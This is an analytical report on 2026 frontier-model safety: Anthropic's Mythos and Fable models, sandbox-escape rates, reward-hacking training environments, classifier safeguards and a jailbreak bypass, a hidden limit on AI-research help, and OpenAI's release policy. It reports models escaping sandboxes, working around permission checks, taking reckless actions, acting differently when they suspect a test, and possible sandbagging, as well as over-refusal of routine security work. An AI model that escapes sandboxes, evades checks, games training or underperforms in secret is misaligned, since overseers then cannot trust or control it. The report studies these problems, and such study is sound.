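So the propensity to leave the sandbox fell while capability rose. But Mythos 5.2 might have been even more capable without the improvement in behavior. The sandbox figures also don't show whether the model now gives up too quickly on difficult tasks that it could have finished by permitted means. Customers would be more likely to notice that than a slightly lower benchmark score.

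Anthropic offered a partial explanation in September, before Mythos 5.2 came out. It suspected that the general decline in biased reasoning across its production models was due to better training environments. In April it had frozen changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and restored those only after they were fixed. It also found that adding environments designed to teach aligned behavior reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In October it extended this kind of training from coding to web search and computer use, and began to remove or fix environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions.

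An experiment supports this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce such behavior, but not that they produced it in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior, and biased reasoning did not become more frequent over the training runs it examined.

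These changes affect what training rewards without removing skills, which would explain why capability didn't have to fall. They still take time. In February, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one.

An escape rate of 3.1% is still high enough to require a secure sandbox. In 100 independent tasks like these, the chance of at least one escape is about 96% (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.957). Models rarely face so many impossible tasks in ordinary work, but developers run hacking tests thousands of times, and some of those tasks may also be impossible.

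### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic ran the sandbox test on its own models, and its earlier assessments give some reason for caution about the results. In its safety document for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models'. By September, it was describing Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier for biased reasoning and recklessness, and it admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The decline from 39% therefore starts from a model that behaved unusually badly.

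METR and the UK AI Security Institute were among the outside groups that tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but he has the impression that METR could run only a few tests. The METR findings he quotes concern the model's research skills, so they don't confirm the sandbox result.

Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, according to Help Net Security. If it behaved well because it suspected that someone was checking, the 3.1% understates how often it would leave a sandbox in real work. Tests could also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may be less careful than it would be on a real company's network. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about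 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

This problem predates the Mythos models. In 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company says it does not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations. Counting such remarks doesn't fully measure the problem, since models can recognize a test without mentioning it. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. A model that is careful only when it thinks the stakes are real can do damage when it makes this mistake.

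Records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. That is far below the 21% in the sandbox test, but that test mostly used tasks the model couldn't solve honestly, which are rare in ordinary work. A lower rate for Mythos 5.2 in such records would be better evidence of improvement than the sandbox score alone. Still, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases per million responses, and monitoring may miss others.

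## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test, has been on sale to people outside the approved organizations since June 2026 as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. These safeguards deal mainly with things people might ask the model to do, whereas Anthropic changed its tests and training to deal with things Claude did without being asked.

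### How the two versions work

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. They differ because safeguard classifiers check Fable's requests and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of June 9, explains the steps:

1. The classifiers look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers.
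2. If they find none of these, Fable answers with its full ability.
3. If they find one, they stop Fable, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.
4. The user sees a notice that this has happened.

A further classifier limits help with building advanced AI models.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the fallback safe because Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the dangerous requests. For the same reason, Opus 4.8 won't be much help with the hardest legitimate work in those fields.

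One benchmark result gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the September versions. Because the two have the same weights, the safeguards probably explain most of the five-point gap, though some of it could be noise. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

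Organizations that need the blocked skills can apply for Mythos. Access began in April with Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that about 200 organizations had access before Fable's launch. Anthropic has since set up a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Each relaxes the safeguards only in its own field, so a vetted biologist's requests still go through the cyber classifiers.

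Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code and suggest fixes for a person to review. Help Net Security reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining a verification program. These customers get much of the defensive benefit of Mythos without unrestricted access to the model.

### Misuse and the agent's own mistakes

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the extra safeguards as targeting "misuse by bad actors". These safeguards do much less about an agent that makes a mistake or exceeds its task. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they share the same underlying model. According to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicates that it is aware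 of crossing a line. Such actions need not involve hacking or biology.

If PocketOS's agent had been running Fable, the classifier that detects cyberattacks would probably not have flagged a login problem in a test environment or an ordinary command to a cloud provider. Even if it had, Opus 4.8 would have taken over, but a weaker model can also delete the wrong volume, as Opus 4.6 did.

The classifiers might help prevent some unauthorized actions, because they check what the model produces as well as what the user asks. If Fable began to attack another company's server without being asked, a classifier could detect and stop the attack. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests don't show how reliable this would be, because Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable's cyber classifiers.

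A check outside the model helps prevent misuse because the model's own judgment is unreliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse, and accepts claims of authorization it can't verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Someone who falsely claims to be testing his own company's network might persuade the model, but he would still have to get past the classifiers.

### Complaints about blocked routine work

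Security professionals complained about Fable within a day of its launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response and forensics to the weaker model.

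Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, found that just asking for secure code triggered the fallback. AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails* quotes his guess that the filter reacted to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are AI models, not lists of words, but a user whose harmless request is blocked can't tell the difference. His example is troubling because every programmer should write secure code, and a safeguard against hacking shouldn't make that harder. Still, Suiche thought it was understandable that Anthropic had started out strict.

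Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive was lower. But because the figure is an average over all users, someone who works in security could trigger the classifiers in most sessions, so it doesn't contradict the complaints.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus for everyone, not Mythos for everyone. The public would then have had the weaker model in all sessions instead of 5% of them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the classifiers made the public worse off, but a weaker one to Palmiotti and Suiche, who objected to where Anthropic had drawn the line.

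### The government's restriction of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both versions. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A better system for verifying users might have let American customers keep their access.

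The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

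If these tests are right, the method gave nobody a skill they couldn't get elsewhere. CyberScoop reports that some security and AI experts sharply disagreed with the government for this reason. Anthropic had given one well-known expert, Katie Moussouris, a copy of the research on the bypass. Her review provides some outside scrutiny, although Anthropic had the most to gain from a favorable view.

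The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day, after a suspension of almost three weeks. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organizations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic had trained another classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It concedes that the classifier also flags more harmless requests, which interrupts programmers during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, Haiku 4.5 could do what the classifier stops Fable from doing, so the classifier can't have made the public much safer, though it probably helped get Fable back on sale.

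### The safety margin

Many of Fable's false positives are deliberate. Some requests are clearly harmful, such as one for a chain of exploits, and some are clearly harmless. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. At launch, Fable's classifiers blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests, and many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin.

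The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through by looking slightly safer than it is. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a safeguard. A weak jailbreak may get a request just past the classifier, but if the margin is wide, requests near the boundary are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic considers the Amazon method a weak jailbreak of this kind. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior at once.

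Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This could happen if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so that fewer harmless requests fall inside the margin. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more easily than those of Opus 5.

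Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmless and harmful work are hard to separate, with the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request to isolate such a component may not be able to determine whether it is for a medicine or a poison.

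Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the biology classifier. People with biology questions therefore got weaker answers so that everyone else could use Fable sooner. For everyday questions about lab results or symptoms, the weaker answers lasted about two months.

### Why an accurate classifier makes mostly wrong blocks

Deliberate caution only partly explains false positives. In an invented example, users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

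| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9% of the blocks are correct (990 ÷ 10,980), even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly blocking 1% of them produces many more blocks than correctly blocking 99% of the harmful ones. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly block only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

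A good classifier can therefore still block many harmless requests, and the developer has to weigh the harm prevented against the work lost. Suppose Anthropic widened the margin so that the classifier caught 99.5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless ones. It would stop five more harmful requests and block 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 4,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a wrong block costs the user $1, the wider margin is worthwhile only if those five requests would have done more than about $4,000 of damage each, on average.

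That is plausible for a request that would help someone attack a hospital, but not for one that repeats a published exploit. A fallback model lowers the cost of a wrong block. If a refusal costs the user $1 but a weaker answer costs only 25 cents, using the fallback lowers the break-even damage to about $1,000. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a wider margin than one whose model simply refuses.

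The average also doesn't show who is affected. In the first version of the example, suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests come from security professionals, and 8,000 of the 9,990 wrong blocks fall on them. They would lose Fable's help on 80% of these requests, while everyone else would lose it on 0.2% of theirs. This pattern would produce complaints like those made in June.

Verified access helps because harmful requests should be much rarer among vetted professionals. Blocking thousands of their legitimate requests to stop one harmful request isn't worthwhile unless that request could do enormous damage. It might do so, because a dishonest member of the program, or a thief with a member's login, would have the less restricted model.

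### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has mostly loosened Fable's safeguards since June:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with a large safety margin | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with another cyber classifier | More blocks on harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
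| September 1 | Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cyber blocks per Claude Code session than with Fable 5 |
| By November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

If the two separate 60% reductions in cybersecurity blocks can be combined, Fable 5.2 makes about 16% as many of these blocks as Fable 5 did in the summer (0.4 × 0.4). The same calculation for biology gives 9% of the level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the September reduction in Claude Code and the later one across several products.

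The figures for Fable 5.2 also suggest that the blocks still mostly affected cybersecurity users. If nearly all blocks were in cybersecurity or biology, a 55% overall reduction means that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The loosening also fit what Anthropic had told Axios in June, that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

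The number of blocks can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. Part of the September reduction came from a policy change, in which Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic describes the reduction both as 60% fewer interventions and as 60% fewer false positives, but the earlier blocks on those searches were intended, so they weren't false positives. Some security professionals may also have taken their work elsewhere, which would reduce the number of blocks.

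The block counts also don't show how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, and it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Before the June launch, bug bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. These results suggest the safeguards are hard to break, but a determined attacker could spend much longer than the Institute did.

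Most of the remaining blocks may be harder to remove. Fable 5.1 still did not handle penetration testing (attacking a client's systems at the client's request), exploit writing or scanning compiled programs for flaws. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would block these tasks for everyone, so professionals who do this work need verified access rather than a better filter.

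The safeguards also reduce customers' privacy, which the block counts don't measure. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, so Anthropic began requiring all Fable and Mythos traffic to be kept for 30 days, even for business customers. In September it relaxed this requirement for eligible customers and announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. By the launch of Fable 5.2, companies including Salesforce and Stripe were testing that system privately.

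### The defenders' "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that such safeguards hinder defenders. To understand an attack, defenders have to take malware apart and work out how an exploit functions, and a classifier may flag their requests for help as attempts to attack someone. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly while an intruder is still in the network. Attackers avoid this delay by using models without such restrictions.

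Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. He writes that the company's primary cloud model refused to help with the forensic work, and that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer can't block requests to it. Bianco doesn't cite a source for the refusal or name the cloud model, so his account is secondhand and isn't evidence about Fable specifically. It is plausible, though, because Lee had reported trouble with the same kind of work in June.

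Assuming the account is right, the case supports Bianco only in part. Hugging Face finished its analysis with a model that anyone can download, but lost time switching to it. Bianco points out that hosting open models is Hugging Face's business, and that most companies couldn't have switched so easily. A hospital's security team probably doesn't have a second model ready, or anyone who knows how to run one.

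There is some tension in Bianco's argument, because blocking can't hurt defenders the most while also being the least effective against attackers. He says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders can use them too, and the penalty is mainly the trouble of keeping a second model ready. If the restricted models are still much better at hacking, defenders lose more without them, but blocking also keeps a valuable tool from attackers.

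His practical advice is sound either way. He recommends that security teams measure how often their model refuses and keep another model available. Companies that might need Mythos or a less restricted Opus should also apply for verified access before an incident, so that they don't have to apply during one. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 should carry a smaller penalty than a plain refusal, but only if Opus 4.8 doesn't also refuse and can do the work.

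### Whether open-weight models make blocking futile

Bianco's point about attackers leads to a more general objection that Fable's classifiers inconvenience honest users without stopping criminals if criminals can download an unrestricted model that is about as good. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Mythos on benchmarks. IBM engineer Jeff Crume adds that even if every responsible company installs safeguards, "it only takes one bad guy" to get around them.

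IBM doesn't say which benchmarks it means. Two models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly in how well they carry out a long attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about hacking. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report are better evidence for the objection, at least for easier tasks. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same exploit demonstration, so blocking those tasks in Fable would hardly slow down an attacker.

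For harder tasks, the objection depends on how far behind the open models are. They trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to an estimate attributed to the UK AI Security Institute. If that is right, the skills that Anthropic restricted in June would become freely available between October 2026 and January 2027. That delay is short, but it applies again with each new model, so the classifiers can keep attackers several months behind the best hacking skills for as long as the gap persists and the safeguards work.

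The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find and fix flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, the Mozilla engineer who praised Mythos 5.2's bug-finding, says each new Claude model has found fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker who later gets an equally good open model will find less to exploit in Firefox. The delay helps much less with software that nobody is repairing, such as an old hospital system whose maker has gone out of business.

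Blocking a task can protect people until an open model can do that task as well as Fable. After that, blocking it hinders honest users and protects almost nobody. Anthropic already reasons this way about jailbreaks. Its proposed severity scale rates a jailbreak as minor on one criterion if weaker, widely available models can do what it enables. Anthropic could apply the same test to its classifiers and stop blocking tasks as open models catch up. Its decision in September to let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code fits this approach, though Anthropic justified it by the value of the work to defenders.

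## Claude's AI research skills: weakening one capability in the model itself

Fable's classifiers block some requests but leave the model's skills intact. Anthropic also tried to make Claude itself give worse answers when asked to help develop advanced AI models. Its stated aim was to slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The restriction was not meant to fix the cause of a particular incident, and none of the accidents and break-ins described so far happened because a model was too good at AI research. The restriction therefore makes Claude less useful immediately in return for a speculative benefit.

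### Fable 5's hidden limit

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it wrote in the system card that it had limited the model's help with "frontier LLM development" because recent models could speed up their own development. The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* quotes Anthropic's examples, which include the software that prepares and runs a new model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

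Fable visibly passes dangerous requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. For requests about AI development, Fable would give a worse answer itself, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated, in a passage quoted by Willison, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, Anthropic would be weakening its answers to more than 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or more than 3% if they used it ten times as much.

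Anthropic said the limit would not affect "the vast majority of coding work". Its traffic estimate supports this, but is only a forecast of how often the limit would apply. It doesn't show how many of the affected requests came from rival labs and how many were harmless but looked similar.

### How steering vectors weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples. The simplest is prompt modification, in which the developer changes or adds instructions before the model reads the request. For instance, the developer could tell the model to give only general advice.

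A steering vector works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a steering vector, researchers can run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and careless answers to the same questions. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *v*, is a direction that roughly corresponds to the contrast. While the model writes an answer, the developer adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

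*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets how strongly the developer shifts the model's behavior. At zero the model behaves normally, a moderate value makes its answers more careless, and a very large value usually produces nonsense. The direction for careless machine learning probably overlaps with the one for careless programming in general, so a developer would want to apply it only to requests that a detector has flagged.

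The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the developer adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A large matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million numbers, while two thin matrices of 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000 contain 160,000 in total, or 0.16% as many. A set this small is easy to load for one request and leave out of the next.

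All three methods leave the skill in the model, so a lab that disguised its training software as ordinary data processing might have received Fable's full help. The methods can also change more than the skill, and a steered model is not quite the same as the one the developer tested. Anthropic at first included a footnote in the system card about the alignment of models with these safeguards, but removed it when it abandoned the hidden version.

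### The argument over disclosure

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden limit "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic gave in to the criticism late on June 10, the day after the launch. It kept the restriction but made it visible, so that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement reported in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

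Engadget also says, incorrectly, that the restriction wasn't in the model's documentation. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card, but hid each use of it. The critics' complaint therefore still holds, because someone who had read page 13 couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened. Fortune (2026) describes the expectation this broke, that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them it won't.

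Hiding a restriction has the advantage of making it harder to evade. When Fable openly hands over a request, a rival lab learns that the safeguard has caught it and can reword the request until it gets through. A quietly worse answer doesn't reveal the safeguard, so the lab might waste weeks of work. But Anthropic had announced the policy, so a well-funded lab could have checked Claude's answers against another model's. A graduate student whose harmless project had set off the safeguard probably wouldn't have checked, and might have concluded that the idea was bad.

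Hidden limits also give users reason to distrust answers that were not weakened, because users don't know how often the safeguard affects them. Suppose 5% of Fable's answers would be poor without the safeguard, and every weakened answer is poor too. The safeguard then causes about 0.6% of the poor answers for a user with 0.03% of requests weakened, and about 90% for a user with 30% weakened.

A hidden limit also makes outside testing less accurate. Even the visible fallback was awkward for evaluators, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal, and could either retry the request on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. A careful evaluator can handle these problems, but with a hidden limit would have recorded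 a score that was too low.

Lambert also called a model that quietly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", as quoted by Understanding AI. This is wrong by the definition that Google DeepMind's researchers use, since Fable was doing what its developer intended. But he has a point about whose interests the model served, because the customer was paying for an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

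After the reversal, Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but wrote, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Events in November supported him, because having secretly weakened Claude before made Anthropic's denial of a new accusation less convincing. *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (Sanjit, 2026) reports that when developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning projects, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained it to do so. He also had to admit that the hidden limits of June had been real, and called them "a mistake".

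Anthropic handled a similar choice better that month, because readers could at least see that it had withheld something. METR had studied how the company uses AI to speed up its own research, and Anthropic redacted much of the report before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

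### Whose research the limit slows

METR's findings support the premise behind the restriction. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If Claude can speed up Anthropic's work this way, it could presumably do something similar for other labs.

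The same findings weaken the claim that the restriction slows AI development overall. Anthropic's staff work with unreleased models, which the limit on Fable doesn't affect. Slowing its rivals would leave Anthropic further ahead, which would make AI safer only if Anthropic used the lead to be more careful. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI startup, thought Anthropic was telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research" (quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*).

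In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi defends the restriction but not the concealment. He argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using its best model to build competing ones, even if its motives are partly commercial. That seems right, since Anthropic's terms already prohibited such use and a company doesn't have to help its competitors. But the public has much less reason to accept lost work for commercial reasons than for safety.

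### Taking a skill out during training

Anthropic could switch Fable 5's hidden limit on for one request and off for the next. A developer who wants to remove the skill from the weights has to change the training by leaving out data, using unlearning, or training the model not to use the skill.

Leaving out data means removing text about the skill before the model learns from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports an experiment that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, preserved more of the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep than discarding whole documents did. In the largest models, token filtering set back medical ability as much as a roughly 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, so someone who stole such a model would have to teach it the subject almost from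 the beginning.

AI research skill is harder to weaken than medical skill. Much of it is ordinary programming, mathematics and experimental method, and filtering those out of the training data would ruin a coding agent. An agent with web access can also look up what its training left out. A milder option is to leave AI research tasks out of reinforcement learning, so that the skill improves less than others. This removes no existing ability, but practice on other programming tasks would probably still make the model better at AI research.

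Unlearning starts with a model that already has the skill. The developer trains it further to minimize something like

*L* = *L*<sub>keep</sub> − *λL*<sub>forget</sub>

where *L*<sub>keep</sub> is the model's error on material it should still handle, *L*<sub>forget</sub> is its error on the unwanted material, and *λ* sets how strongly the developer wants the model to forget. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong. A larger *λ* suppresses the skill more thoroughly but usually does more damage to its neighbors.

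Unlearning also tends to hide a skill more than erase it, and further training on a little related material can bring it back. That is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. It matters less for Fable, since customers reach it only through a company's servers and can't alter the weights. But Anthropic might restore the skill by accident in later training.

Training against a skill means rewarding the model for declining to use it. Developers can choose which requests the model learns to decline, but this makes the model less inclined to use the skill without removing it, so a persuasive user may still be able to draw it out. Rewarding poor answers instead of refusals would be worse, because it would teach the model to pretend to be less able than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. The model could then also underperform on the tests that developers use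 to decide what safeguards it needs.

Anthropic reported trying to limit Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, but any reduction was at best partial, since the model still broke into a real company's database during a test.

### Fable 5.2 and the evidence on ordinary programming

Fable 5.2 may have a limit of this kind built into its weights. METR tested an early version that was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to a description quoted by thezvi. It is unclear whether Anthropic intended this apparent decline, because the last stages of training can also weaken one skill by accident while improving another.

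thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose, to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. The company takes further precautions if AI doubles the pace of its research and development. Its estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, and 32 of the 100 times it recalculated the figure, the result was 2 or more. But the day after the release, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. If it had weakened Fable 5.2 to avoid the threshold, it gained very little.

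Anthropic told METR that the early version solved "a clear majority" of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The early version also nearly completed a long task of which earlier models had finished half to three quarters. These results are best treated as an upper limit for the released model, which could be slightly or much weaker.

For ordinary programming there are scores for the released versions. The first row comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and the others from thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

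| Programming benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 67.6% |
| ProgramBench | 87.6% | 85.6% |

Customers who write ordinary software evidently got a better model on the whole. That doesn't show that weakening its research skills would do no harm to its programming, because a newer model should improve anyway. Part of the gain on Terminal-Bench may also come from looser cyber safeguards, since the stricter ones on Fable 5.1 probably lowered its score by several points. The two-point fall on ProgramBench could be noise or a side effect of the training. Comparing the early and released versions of Fable 5.2 on the same programming tests would be more informative.

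### Removal compared with a visible fallback

Users can't restore a skill that is missing from the weights by writing a better prompt. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable's cyber safeguards succeeded only because the underlying model could still write exploits. Anyone who stole the model wouldn't get the removed skill either. Removal also doesn't require reading customers' requests, so Anthropic wouldn't need to keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse of that skill.

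However, removing a skill from a model affects all its users. A developer can relax a classifier for a vetted university group, but can't give the group a skill the model no longer has. For that, it would have to maintain and guard a second, unrestricted version. Safety researchers would be affected because they also train models, debug training software and run experiments. Anthropic's own researchers would be too, unless they kept a stronger version for themselves.

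Removing the skill could also reduce the model's usefulness by more than it appears to. If a safeguard halves the value of the 0.03% of requests it affects, customers lose 0.015% of the value they get from the model. If removing the skill made every answer 0.1% less useful, they would lose almost seven times as much. Programming benchmarks, which easily move by a point or two, could not detect a change that small. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report no measurable effect on ordinary programming even if removing the skill had reduced the model's value more than the safeguard would have.

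A visible fallback is therefore the better choice for AI research. The skill is too close to ordinary programming to remove without weakening that too, and Anthropic can loosen a fallback that proves too strict. Removal makes more sense for a skill that few customers need and that could do enormous damage if someone stole the model, such as designing a biological weapon. Even then, removal could make the model worse at vaccine research, since most of that work uses closely related skills.

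## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: limited release and cancelled release

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model can still limit how much of the model it sells, and to whom. In September 2026 OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but withheld the model's strongest hacking skills from the public. Later that month, less than four weeks after the release, it cancelled an update planned for October, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the update did not reliably stay within what users had authorized.

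### What the Critical level means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities, and Critical is the highest level of risk in it. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
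- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

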